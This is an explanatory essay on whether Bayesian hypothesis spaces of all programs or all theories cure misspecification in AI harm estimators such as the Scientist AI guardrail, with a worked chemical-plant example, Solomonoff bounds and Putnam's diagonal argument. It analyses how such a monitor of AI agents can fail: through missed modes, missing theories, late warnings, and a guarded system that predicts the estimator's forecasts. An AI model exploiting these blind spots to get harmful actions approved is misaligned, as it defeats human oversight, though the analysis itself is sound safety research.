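# Do hypothesis spaces of all programs or all natural-language theories solve the misspecification problem?

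## The claim that a large enough space must contain the truth

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data in which the learner assigns probabilities to many theories and updates them as observations come in. A theory, or hypothesis, is a description of the world that assigns a probability to every possible observation. A theory's prior is the probability the learner gives it before seeing any data, and the learner's hypothesis space is the set of theories with a prior above zero. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the theory's probability given the data.

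The rule moves weight only among theories that already have some. A learner is misspecified if its space does not contain the process that produces the data. More evidence cannot fix this, because it can only favor the wrong theory that predicts best. One proposed cure is to make the space so large that it must contain the truth, for instance by including all computer programs or all theories that can be written in words. The proposal matters in AI safety because some researchers want to build harm estimators, which estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm so that risky actions can be refused. A harm estimator whose space lacks the relevant hazard would report a low probability of harm and approve the hazardous action.

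### Bayes' rule in a chemical plant

In an invented example, software controls a chemical plant, and a harm estimator blocks any proposed action whose estimated probability of harm is above 5 percent. The software proposes dosing two additives into the same tank at full rate. Each additive is harmless by itself. In the last three batches, traces of both met in a shared pipe, and all three batches ran warm.

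The estimator has two theories about warm batches. Under the no-fault theory, batches run warm by chance, one time in ten. Under the sticking-valve theory, a cooling valve jams now and then, and four batches in ten run warm. The plant has a good record, so the priors are 90 percent for no fault and 10 percent for the valve. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability that the theory gave to what actually happened, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

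$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{theory}) \times P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory})}{\text{sum of the same product over all theories in the space}}$$

Three warm batches in a row have probability 0.1³ = 0.001 under the no-fault theory and 0.4³ = 0.064 under the valve theory. Multiplying by the priors of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.0009 and 0.0064, so the posterior is about 12 percent for no fault and 88 percent for the valve. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that a confirmed prediction raises the probability of a hypothesis when the observation was more probable under it than under its alternatives. The comparison includes only the alternatives on the list, so the valve theory can rise from 10 to 88 percent and still be wrong.

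The estimator averages its theories' forecasts of harm, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Neither theory covers mixing the additives, so under both, the dosing leaves the chance of a pressure accident that year at the plant's ordinary 1 percent. The average is therefore also 1 percent, and the action goes ahead.

Suppose the additives do react. Traces of both make a batch run warm 80 percent of the time, and the full dose has a 50 percent chance of bursting the tank. If the estimator had given this reaction theory a prior of 1 percent and reduced the priors of the other two theories in proportion, the same three batches would have led it to a different conclusion.

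| Theory | Prior | Probability of three warm batches | Posterior | Chance of an accident after dosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 89.1% | 0.001 | 7.2% | 1% |
| Sticking valve | 9.9% | 0.064 | 51.3% | 1% |
| Additives react | 1.0% | 0.512 | 41.5% | 50% |

The weighted average is now about 21 percent, and the estimator refuses. The reaction theory has enough weight to cause this even though it is not the leading explanation at this point.

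### Absent theories and missed theories

Realizability is the assumption that the true theory is in the hypothesis space with a prior above zero. The two-theory estimator violates it by giving the reaction a prior of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any likelihood. After ten batches, eight of them warm (just what the reaction would produce on average), this estimator puts more than 99.9 percent on the sticking valve. Its harm estimate is still 1 percent, because it is an average over the theories in the space and every one of them gives 1 percent.

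An estimator can also go wrong when its space contains the reaction theory. No machine can sum over millions of theories, let alone infinitely many, so in practice the estimator would rely on an approximate sampler, a procedure (often a neural network) that draws theories roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Suppose that the sampler draws a hundred theories about the plant and none of them involves a reaction. The estimate is again 1 percent, though exact arithmetic over the same space gives 21 percent. A correct sampler would miss a theory with 41.5 percent of the posterior in all hundred draws less than once in 10²³ attempts, so the network must have learned the wrong weights.

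Such a theory is usually called a missed mode, a mode being a peak of the probability distribution. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio ranked the possible errors of a sampler in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024). Spurious theories, which the network draws although the data do not support them, mostly make the system too cautious. Slightly wrong probabilities call for more training and a safety margin. Missed modes are the serious danger, because they produce confidently wrong predictions about harm, and because drawing more samples does not expose theories to which the network gives almost no probability.

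An operator who reads 1 percent and then sees the tank burst can't tell whether the estimator's hypothesis space lacked the true theory or its search missed it. If the theory was absent, its prior was zero and no amount of computing would recover it, but a larger space could. If the search missed the theory, the space was already large enough and the estimator needs a better search. Enlarging the space may therefore fix the plant's estimator, or it may only turn an absent theory into a missed one.

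### The claim as its authors state it

Bengio's 2024 essay represents theories as computer programs, which can express any computable function. Because he places no limit on the programs' size or form, he is "confident that a correct explanation, at least one conceivable by a human, is included". Each program's prior probability is proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its description length, the number of bits needed to write it in a fixed language. Infinitely many theories cannot have equal probabilities that sum to 1, so any prior must favor some over others, and this one favors simpler theories.

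Longer theories lose prior probability quickly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give the example of a theory that needs ten extra bits and so loses a factor of 1,024 in prior probability. They count this as an advantage because the longer theories they have in mind include a hidden agenda, and the extra text makes those theories unlikely. But the penalty is the same whatever the extra bits describe. The reaction theory in the plant is the no-fault theory plus a clause about two additives, and that clause also takes extra bits. The 1 percent prior in the table corresponds to about six and a half bits more than the no-fault theory, which is less than one typed character.

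Bengio's safety argument depends on the truth being in the space. He argues that the correct theory must be among the plausible ones, meaning those that keep a high posterior after the data, because it accounts for the data as well as any theory can. So if no plausible theory predicts harm from an action, the correct theory doesn't either, and the action is safe. His decision rule therefore rejects an action if any single theory's posterior, multiplied by the probability of harm under that theory, exceeds a threshold. In the plant example, the reaction theory scores 0.415 × 0.5, about 21 percent, so the rule rejects the action. If the space leaves out the reaction, the highest score is under 1 percent.

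Bengio's argument is valid, but it explicitly assumes that the correct theory has a reasonable, finite description length and that the data are genuine and not consistently erroneous. He also qualifies the claim by human conceivability, referring to the correct theory "or at least the best hypothesis that a human could conceive" from existing pieces. Finding the best theory people could assemble is a weaker guarantee than finding the true one. For the plant the difference hardly matters, because any chemist can conceive of two additives reacting. The two-theory estimator failed because its list of theories was poor, not because of the limits of human thought. The difference would matter for a hazard that nobody has the concepts to describe.

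*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the claim more formally. It starts from true-or-false statements about the world in natural language, mathematics or code. Its theories are causal models, which are programs that give, for each statement, a rule for working out its truth from the statements that cause it and some random noise. Every causal model must have a prior above zero. A model is correct when conditioning the prior on it yields P\*, the true probability distribution. Requirement 3.11 is that at least one correct model exists, and since that model must have a positive prior, realizability follows.

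"Requirement" is the right word, because nothing in the paper proves it. The support comes in a remark (3.12) that points to the generality of the language, "natural language, mathematics, and computer code of unrestricted length", and to the Church–Turing thesis, the principle that a computer program can carry out any effective method of calculation. From this the remark concludes that every known scientific model would be expressible. That is probably so, but it falls short of the requirement. Newtonian mechanics is a known scientific model, it fits on a page, and it is not correct in the paper's sense, because its probabilities differ from the true ones. What has to be expressible is the process that generates the data, and the success of past science at writing down good approximations is only indirect evidence about that. (Nor could a real machine hold the whole space, since no computable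 predictor contains every computable theory.)

The paper acknowledges this dependence, stating that the posterior can be wrong under misspecification, insufficient data or a bad prior. It defines an honest system as one that reports the posterior faithfully, even when the posterior is wrong. Related papers have the same dependence. For example, the harm bounds in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) assume that the true theory is in the set, and its prior appears directly in the formulas.

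### The guardrail that depends on it

The main harm estimator to which people apply this claim is the guardrail in Scientist AI, a design that Bengio and his collaborators are pursuing at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. Its central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement and a context and returns a probability, with the Bayesian posterior as its training target. The Predictor has no goals, and ordinary code determines how its probabilities are used. Before releasing an answer, that code gets from the Predictor the probability of a designated harm with and without the release. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold, the system returns a "no prediction" symbol instead.

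LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates this with a user who asks whether a procedure would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the procedure would succeed and a 30 percent chance that releasing this first figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no figure. The same comparison works for the plant, where the controller either doses or does nothing, and doing nothing carries an ordinary 1 percent risk. The two-theory estimator finds that dosing increases the log-odds of an accident by exactly zero, while the three-theory estimator finds an increase of about 3.3, which multiplies the odds by 27.

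The design also covers the actions of other AI systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, Bengio described its near-term use as a filter that rejects actions by existing agents when it predicts they will be harmful. The 2025 paper proposes building this filter by adapting current language models and leaving the full Bayesian system for later. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the full system was still being built as of November 2026.

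### What the cure would have to do

For a large hypothesis space to solve the misspecification problem at the plant, a reaction theory must have a prior above zero, the sampler must draw that theory about as often as its posterior probability warrants, and the draws must push the harm estimate past 5 percent before the controller opens the valves.

The size of the space addresses whether it includes the true theory, but Bengio, Cohen and colleagues promise much less about finding that theory. They compare the search to a visually impaired person's attempt to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and they accept that nothing short of visiting every spot on the map guarantees finding them all. Their partial remedy is to give the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed, so that it at least overlooks none of those.

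Even with a perfect sampler, the estimator's harm estimate can rise too late. Bengio suggests that known theories would have short descriptions, because a program could cite the relevant entry in the stock of human knowledge. If that stock has a million entries, pointing to one takes 20 bits, so suppose the reaction theory takes 20 more bits to describe than the sticking valve. Each warm batch is twice as probable under the reaction as under the valve, which offsets one of those bits. The harm estimate then crosses 5 percent only after seventeen warm batches in a row. If the controller asks to dose both additives after the tenth, the estimator approves, even though the true theory is in its space, the sampler draws it at the correct rate, and the computed posterior is correct. According to the 2026 paper, its theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognizes a hazard from the data it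 happens to have.

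## How a mixture over all programs keeps prediction error bounded

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting data by averaging the forecasts of all computer programs, with more weight on the shorter ones. Bengio's space of programs, with its prior of 2⁻ᴸ, descends from this idea, and theorems about Solomonoff's average are the main mathematical support for solving misspecification by enlarging the hypothesis space. The theorems concern a predictor that sees a sequence of bits one at a time and, before each one, gives the probability that it will be 1. The plant's history can be written as such a sequence, with 1 for a warm batch and 0 for a normal one, and so can any other data a computer can store.

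### Building the mixture

*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) starts from a simple kind of computer, the monotone Turing machine. It reads bits from an input tape, moving only forward, and writes bits to an output tape, where it can't change them later. A universal machine, U, is a monotone machine that can imitate every other one. Its input starts with a code for the machine to imitate, and U then handles the rest of the input as that machine would. No code is the beginning of another code, so it is always clear where the code ends.

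Feeding a machine fair coin flips turns it into a theory, which gives a string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x. For example, a machine that reads two flips at a time and writes 1 only when both are heads expresses the theory that one batch in four runs warm. A machine that ignores its input and always writes 0 expresses the theory that no batch runs warm. Together, the machines cover every probability distribution that a program can compute.

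The universal mixture, M, comes from feeding coin flips to U itself. Chance now picks the code as well as the rest of the input, and any particular string of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ. The probability that U's output begins with x is therefore

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and each program counts only up to the bit at which U has finished writing x. To forecast the next bit after x, one divides: the probability of a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

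The probabilities of a 0 and a 1 add up to slightly less than one. As Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, explains, some programs write x and then stop, or run forever without writing anything more, so they count toward M(x) but toward neither continuation. Mathematicians call a distribution with such a gap a semimeasure. One can rescale M to close the gap, and the results below survive the rescaling. (No algorithm can compute M exactly, which is a separate and more serious problem.)

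### Dominance

Most of the theory rests on one short argument. Each program that makes U write anything begins with the code of some machine, so one can sort the sum by those codes. Write I(i) for the code of machine i and νᵢ(x) for the probability that machine i gives to x. Then

$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\nu_i(x) \;\ge\; 2^{-\ell(I(j))}\,\nu_j(x) \quad\text{for any machine } j.$$

The inequality holds because no term in the sum is negative, so dropping all but one of them can only make the total smaller. If the source of the data is a computable distribution μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest code for a machine that produces it, this gives

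$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

This property is dominance. It holds for every string x, however long, and the constant in front does not change as the data accumulate.

Dominance turns into a statement about prediction through log loss, a standard score for probability forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability q to what happened loses log₂(1/q) bits, so an event forecast at 50 percent costs 1 bit and one forecast at 1 percent costs 6.6. Losses add up over a sequence because the probabilities multiply. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality gives

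$$\log_2\frac{1}{M(x)} \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{\mu(x)} + K(\mu).$$

So M's total loss exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the source by at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence is. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) stresses that this holds on each outcome sequence and against any predictor in the pool. The bound therefore doesn't require the assumption that μ generated the data.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain intuitively why the excess loss stops growing. They treat each theory as an expert and its posterior as the learner's trust in it. When an expert forecasts better than the learner, Bayes' rule raises the learner's trust in that expert. The learner therefore comes to copy the expert before its excess loss relative to the expert exceeds log(1/p), where p is its initial trust in the expert.

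### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

If μ did generate the data, M's forecasts also approach the true probabilities. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu) + O(1)$$

where x₍<t₎ is everything observed before step t, **E** is the average over sequences that μ produces, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on μ.

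Besides dominance, the proof needs only one inequality. When the data come from μ, the squared gap between M's and μ's forecasts at any step is at most half of M's expected excess log loss at that step. The relative entropy Dₙ(μ‖M) is the total of this expected excess loss over n steps, measured in natural logarithms, so one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* sums the inequality over all steps and uses dominance to cap the total expected excess loss at ln 2 · K(μ). The expected sum of squared gaps is therefore finite, so the gaps shrink to zero with probability one.

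### A source of 1,000 bits

Suppose the shortest program for the source takes 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of plain text. If the source is deterministic, M makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses, however long the sequence runs. Each wrong guess at least halves M(x), because M gave the bit that turned up a probability of at most one half, and dominance keeps M(x) from falling below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

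For a random source the squared gaps add up to about 347 at most, leaving out the constant. A gap of more than 0.1, such as forecasting 25 percent when the truth is 40, adds more than 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of such gaps is below 34,700. At ten batches a day, the plant would take nine and a half years to run that many batches. Learning will often be much faster, but the theorem doesn't rule out a slow case. It also doesn't determine when the errors occur. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that even on a sequence that a program generates, M's confidence in the right next bit approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function. No computable timetable can therefore give the time by which the remaining error will have fallen below a given level.

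The sum also gives every step equal weight, regardless of the stakes. At the plant, the true chance that the full dose bursts the tank was 50 percent, and the two-theory estimator forecast 1 percent. If the tank bursts, the estimator's log loss is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, higher than that of the true forecast. A bound of 1,000 bits would allow 177 such bursts.

One can attach costs to the decisions instead. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, lets someone choose an action at each step on the basis of the forecast, with a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the action and on what happens next. If L is the expected total loss of a person who knows the source, then the loss of a person relying on M is at most

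$$\Big(\sqrt{L} + \sqrt{2\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)}\Big)^2.$$

Suppose each spoiled batch counts as one unit of loss and the source is 1,000 bits long. If an informed operator spoils no batches, M spoils at most 1,386. If the informed operator spoils a million over a very long run, M spoils at most about 1.076 million, or 7.6 percent more. The guarantee is therefore strong in relative terms when losses are frequent and small, but weak for a disaster that must not happen even once.

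### When no program is right

None of this helps directly if no program generates the data. But dominance holds on every sequence whatever its origin, so it also allows a comparison with a program that is merely close to the truth. Let μ be the true source, computable or not, and let ν be any theory in the mixture, with prior weight w_ν. Then

$$\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{M(x)} = \ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)} + \ln\frac{\nu(x)}{M(x)} \;\le\; \ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)} + \ln\frac{1}{w_\nu}.$$

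Averaging both sides over the sequences that μ produces turns the first two ratios into relative entropies. The inequality is true for every ν, so the best one gives the tightest limit:

$$D_n(\mu\,\|\,M) \;\le\; \min_{\nu}\Big[\ln\frac{1}{w_\nu} + D_n(\mu\,\|\,\nu)\Big].$$

Hutter makes this argument for a nearby theory whose distance from the truth stays below a constant, but the same steps work if the distance keeps growing. The first term in the brackets grows with the theory's length and the second with its inaccuracy. Over n steps, M predicts about as well as the program that best balances length and accuracy.

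Any Bayesian mixture satisfies this inequality, including the plant's two-theory estimator. Batches run warm 80 percent of the time, but the estimator's two theories predict 10 and 40 percent. The sticking valve theory is closer, and its predictions have an average loss 0.48 bits per batch higher than predictions from the true rate. This excess reaches about 480 bits after a thousand batches and keeps growing as long as the plant runs. A mixture over all programs repairs the misspecification for prediction, because it includes a program that produces warm batches at a rate of 80 percent, and its total excess loss never exceeds that program's length in bits.

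A harder case is a source outside even the largest hypothesis space. Suppose the rate of warm batches is a number that begins 0.3000 and continues with digits that no program can generate. No theory in the mixture is true, but programs can contain a rounded version of the rate. Keeping more binary digits makes the program longer and its forecasts more accurate.

| Binary digits kept | Loss from rounding over a million batches | Total, apart from the rest of the program |
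|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 9,200 bits | more than 9,200 bits |
| 10 | at most 0.8 bits | at most 10.8 bits |
| 20 | under 0.001 bits | about 20 bits |

The best number of digits is about ten for a million batches, and it rises by about one each time the number of batches quadruples. M's total excess loss therefore keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of batches. After a million batches, it averages about a hundred-thousandth of a bit per batch, not counting the fixed part of the program.

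Laplace's rule gives the same result more simply. It forecasts the next batch from the record alone: after k warm batches out of n, the probability of another is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, use the fact that this rule is a short program averaging over all possible rates, including those that no program can compute. For a rate near 0.3, a formula from Hutter's 2007 paper gives the rule an expected excess of about 9.8 bits after a million batches. M contains the rule, so M's expected excess is at most that much plus the rule's length. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* extends the argument to every computable average over a family of theories, even when the individual theories are not computable.

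M forecasts each next batch almost exactly, but it can still be wrong about the source. Leike shows that M gives probability zero to the true statement that the long-run rate equals this incomputable number. No amount of data will change that probability.

The guarantee is also weak when no program predicts well. Leike describes a sequence in which each bit is whichever one the predictor considers less probable. If the predictor is M, it loses at least 1 bit per step, which is what guessing by coin flip would lose. Dominance then implies that any program of K bits loses at least n − K bits over n steps. M still matches the best program, but that program does hardly better than coin flips. Demski and Garrabrant give a more everyday version, in which someone maps a road while a crew who can see the map builds the road to prove it wrong. A harm estimator might face something similar if the system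 it guards against can predict its forecasts.

How much one must assume about the source of the observations depends on the guarantee one wants. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) contrasts two guarantees for a version of the universal predictor that can consult an oracle, an imagined device that answers questions no program can. Each limits the margin by which the predictor can do worse than a rival. The first covers every possible sequence of observations, with a margin that grows with the information content of the rival. The second covers all rivals, computable or not, with a margin equal to the complexity of the process that generates the observations. Only the second requires that process to be simple, and the paper notes that it is not always clear which process to name. If several sources seem plausible at first, one could choose their average, the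 one that fits best, or a "source" that produces exactly the observed data with certainty.

Every theory in the mixture has to assign a probability to the whole stream of observations, but some theories, such as the claim that two additives react, describe only a small part of it. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, asks whether a universal predictor can compete with strategies that specify only part of the process. The setting again uses oracles, but here programs can query an oracle about programs that have access to the same oracle.

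### From one sequence to a corpus

Solomonoff's predictor learns from a single sequence, whereas the neural networks that would serve as harm estimators learn from a corpus, a large collection of separate documents in no meaningful order. Joining the documents into one sequence makes their order part of the data. If the files are sorted alphabetically, the predictor will learn the sorting too.

Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, adds a layer to avoid this. M depends on the choice of universal machine, and Young puts a prior on the machines themselves, written H. Each machine Uᵢ forecasts a document x with its own universal mixture Pᵢ, and the combined forecast is the weighted average

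$$P_H(x) = \sum_i H(U_i)\,P_i(x).$$

After each document, a machine's weight is multiplied by the probability it assigned to that document. Machines that assigned the corpus high probability come to dominate the average, and the order of the documents doesn't affect the final weights. Young compares this reweighting to training, and using the reweighted average on a new document to running the trained model.

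The earlier argument then applies to the corpus as a whole. If one machine U_μ generates all the documents, dropping every other term from the sum shows that the total excess loss is less than log₂(1/H(U_μ)). With a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ on that machine, the total excess is under 1,000 bits however many documents the corpus contains. Over a million documents, that averages less than a thousandth of a bit per document.

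The hierarchy does not enlarge the set of possible predictors. Young proves that averaging universal mixtures yields another universal mixture, so training on a corpus is equivalent to replacing one universal machine with another that suits the data better. The result adds a limit on the error of an ideal system that has learned from separate documents. Young also relates it to a 2024 experiment by Yu Zhao and colleagues, in which language models learned better when each document was processed separately than when documents ran together.

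The bound assumes that documents are exchangeable, meaning that any order is equally probable, which is only roughly true of real corpora, where texts quote and answer one another. Young also assumes, without proof, that a program can approximate the averages that exchangeability implies. Finally, the bound applies only to documents from the source that produced the corpus. A harm estimator has to judge untried procedures, and a report on one may well not come from that source.

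### Approximations do not inherit the bound

A trained network can at best approximate M, and one might hope that a very close approximation would have nearly the same guarantee. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that it need not. The theorem concerns predictors whose relative entropy from M, averaged over data drawn from M itself, is at most some small number η. For any η above zero there are infinitely many sources μ on which the worst such predictor has a total squared error of at least a constant times

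$$K(\mu) + \eta\,2^{K(\mu)}.$$

The construction uses an opening that is rare under M but certain under one particular source. The approximation copies M except after that opening, where it forecasts badly for N steps. If M gives the opening probability q, the bad forecasts add at most about qN to the average discrepancy, so N can be enormous if q is tiny. But if the data come from the source that always starts this way, the predictor forecasts badly for all N steps.

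For a 40-bit source, the exact mixture's total squared error is about 14. If η is one millionth, the second term of the lower bound is about 1.1 million. For a 1,000-bit source with the same η, that term has more than 290 digits.

This is a worst case, and the proof gives no reason to think that training produces networks with errors in just these places. But ordinary training wouldn't prevent them either, because it penalizes mistakes in proportion to how often the situation comes up. The construction depends on rare situations, such as a hazard that hardly appears in the training data.

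### Predictions and actions

Even for the exact mixture, the bounds cover only forecasts of a sequence that the predictor then observes. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this much does not require realizability. They read AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent that picks actions by their expected reward under the universal mixture, as not needing to assume that the world is computable, because its forecasts do about as well as those of any computable predictor. But they warn that without realizability the posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities may be badly calibrated, and the learner may misjudge hidden variables or causal structure. At the plant, whether a valve sticks is a hidden variable, and whether mixing additives heats a batch is a question of causal structure.

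They report that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. One result is that AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the environment is drawn from the universal mixture. They consider this fairly trivial because it nearly restates AIXI's definition. The other result is for a modified agent that uses Thompson sampling, which means it picks a theory at random according to the posterior, acts for a while as if that theory were true, and then picks again. In the long run this agent does as well as possible if some program with access to random bits describes the environment.

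Realizability is not enough, though. Leike proves that a Bayesian agent whose hypothesis space contains the true environment learns the value of the course of action it follows. It need not learn the value of actions it doesn't take, because it gets no evidence about their outcomes, and a harm estimator has to forecast those outcomes. In ten years of batches, the plant has never dosed both additives at full rate. A program with the right rate of warm batches and no clause about mixing would satisfy every bound above on that record but still assign that dose the ordinary 1 percent risk.

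An agent using Thompson sampling gathers the missing evidence by sometimes trying things out, which at the plant would mean opening both valves to see what happens. Leike can limit the total reward such an agent misses out on while it learns, but only by also assuming that the environment lets it recover from its mistakes, which would not be true if the tank burst.

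## Why no computable predictor contains every computable theory

The universal mixture has its guarantees because it contains every computable theory. But no program can compute the mixture, and the harm estimator at the plant has to be a program. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no program can keep all the theories, even if it gives up something less important, such as their exact weights.

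### Putnam's construction

Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal rule for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam took such a rule to be a design for a universal learning machine and set two conditions for it. The machine should eventually detect any pattern that a program can generate, and it should itself be computable, but no machine can meet both conditions.

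Take any program p that reads the record so far and returns a probability that the next bit is 1. Then build against p the kind of sequence on which M does no better than coin flips, by running p at each step and writing the bit it considers no more likely than the other:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p(1\mid x_1\dots x_t) \ge \tfrac12 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Since p is a program, the procedure that generates the sequence is one too, so the sequence is computable. At each step, p assigns the actual next bit a probability of at most one half, so its log loss is at least n bits after n steps, while the program that generates the sequence has zero loss. If p contained that program as a theory, dominance would keep p's extra loss below a constant for all n. So p leaves out at least one computable theory.

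Laplace's rule forecasts a warm batch with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k warm batches out of n. Its first forecast is 1/2, so the construction makes the first batch normal. The forecast drops to 1/3, so the next batch is warm. That returns the forecast to 1/2, and the batches alternate forever. The pattern is easy to see, but after a thousand batches Laplace's rule has lost about 1,005 bits, slightly more than the 1,000 that a constant forecast of 1/2 would lose.

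This predictor is easy to repair by adding the theory that batches alternate. But the repaired predictor is still a program, so the construction gives a new sequence on which it fails. The same happens after every further repair that a program can carry out.

The argument has a small gap. A program may be able to compute its probabilities only to a chosen precision, so it can't always tell which of two nearly equal ones is smaller. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) closes this gap by using approximate values. The next bit may then have a probability slightly above one half, say up to 0.51, but the predictor still loses at least 0.97 bits per step.

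### How strange the missing theories are

Carnap objected that some of these patterns were not serious hypotheses. He said no physicist would consider Putnam's example, a law by which exactly the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red. Putnam answered that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so a proper reconstruction of those methods should be able to as well.

The missing theory is at most slightly longer than the predictor, because its program consists of the predictor's code plus a few lines. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asks whether a simple computable algorithm could be universal at least over large sets of simple sequences. Putnam's construction implies that any predictor learning every sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself be about n bits long or longer. Otherwise, the sequence it fails to learn would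 be among those sequences.

This makes the theorem less alarming for a large estimator. If the estimator is a network with a trillion parameters of eight bits each, the theory it misses is about eight trillion bits long, and even the universal mixture could lose that many bits before learning it. The estimator's loss exceeds that amount only after eight trillion steps, or about two billion years at the plant's ten batches a day. So Putnam's argument refutes the claim that a buildable estimator contains all programs, but it doesn't show that the estimator will miss an ordinary chemical hazard. The missing theories matter more when something in the world reacts to the estimator's forecasts.

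### How the universal mixture escapes

The universal mixture M avoids the contradiction by failing Putnam's second condition. A program can approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2⁻ˡ whenever one of length ℓ produces output that begins with x. But we never know how far the total is from M(x), because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls such a function lower semicomputable.

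M's forecasts are harder to approximate than M itself, because a forecast is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). Estimates of both numbers rise at unknown rates, so the estimated ratio can move up and down. Sterkenburg proves with a variant of Putnam's construction that no program can approximate the forecasts even from below. If one could, we could build a sequence by writing 1s until the program's estimate of the probability that the next bit is 1 exceeds one half, then writing a 0, and repeating. The estimate must eventually exceed one half each time, because M learns any sequence that continues with 1s forever. The resulting sequence is computable, so M's forecasts should converge on it, but M gives 1 a probability above one half just before each of the infinitely many 0s.

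A program can therefore compute M's forecasts only in the limit. Its estimates converge to the right value, but it can't compute a margin of error for any of them. If the program estimated a 1 percent chance that a tank would burst, its estimate could be 21 percent after another hour of computing.

No predictor that is computable in the limit, including M, contains all predictors of that kind, because Putnam's construction also works at that level. So the problem remains even if we count all of them as legitimate. According to Sterkenburg, the same is true at each higher level of the standard hierarchy of computability.

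### Neth's dilemma

One familiar objection to the universal mixture M is that it depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, since a theory that is short on one machine may be long on another. The standard answer is that any two universal mixtures dominate each other, so their forecasts converge with probability one as the data grow. Another familiar objection is that M is uncomputable, and the standard answer is to use a computable approximation.

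In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that two defences of Solomonoff prediction do not work together: that universal mixtures converge, and that they can be computably approximated. Every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another approximation may give the same sequence a positive probability. The theorem that universal mixtures converge requires them to give probability zero to the same events, so it doesn't cover their approximations.

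Suppose one estimator uses Laplace's rule alone, and another splits its prior evenly between Laplace's rule and the theory that batches alternate, starting with a normal one. If the batches do alternate, the second estimator gives the alternating theory more than 99.9 percent probability after ten batches, while the first keeps forecasting close to one half, however many batches it sees. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that covers such cases. If one predictor gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it also gives positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement while seeing the same data.

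A defender of universal priors can therefore keep the convergence only by accepting a prior that no machine can use. Anyone who uses an approximation instead must justify the choice of universal machine and of approximation, because more data may not make that choice irrelevant. One could allow only approximations that agree about which sequences are possible, but they would all exclude the same computable sequences before any data arrive.

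One reply is that an agent's real probabilities remain those of the universal mixture, and approximations are only tools for reporting them. Neth considers this reply but doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior, rather than just act on a computable one. The reply is even weaker for a harm estimator, because the estimate used to decide whether the valves stay shut is always the output of a program.

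The dilemma concerns guarantees and doesn't show that real estimators will disagree. Two good estimators with access to the same chemistry textbooks would probably agree about the additives. But their agreement would come from the textbooks and from similar design choices. One could say the same of two estimators with short, well-chosen lists of theories.

### Incomputability as the price of completeness

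Some defenders accept that M is incomputable because they think completeness requires it. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka observed in 1965 that, by Putnam's proof, any optimal method must be incomputable, so incomputability is hardly a defect of a particular method. Solomonoff argued in 1997 that his probabilities could still serve as a "gold standard" for the systems people build.

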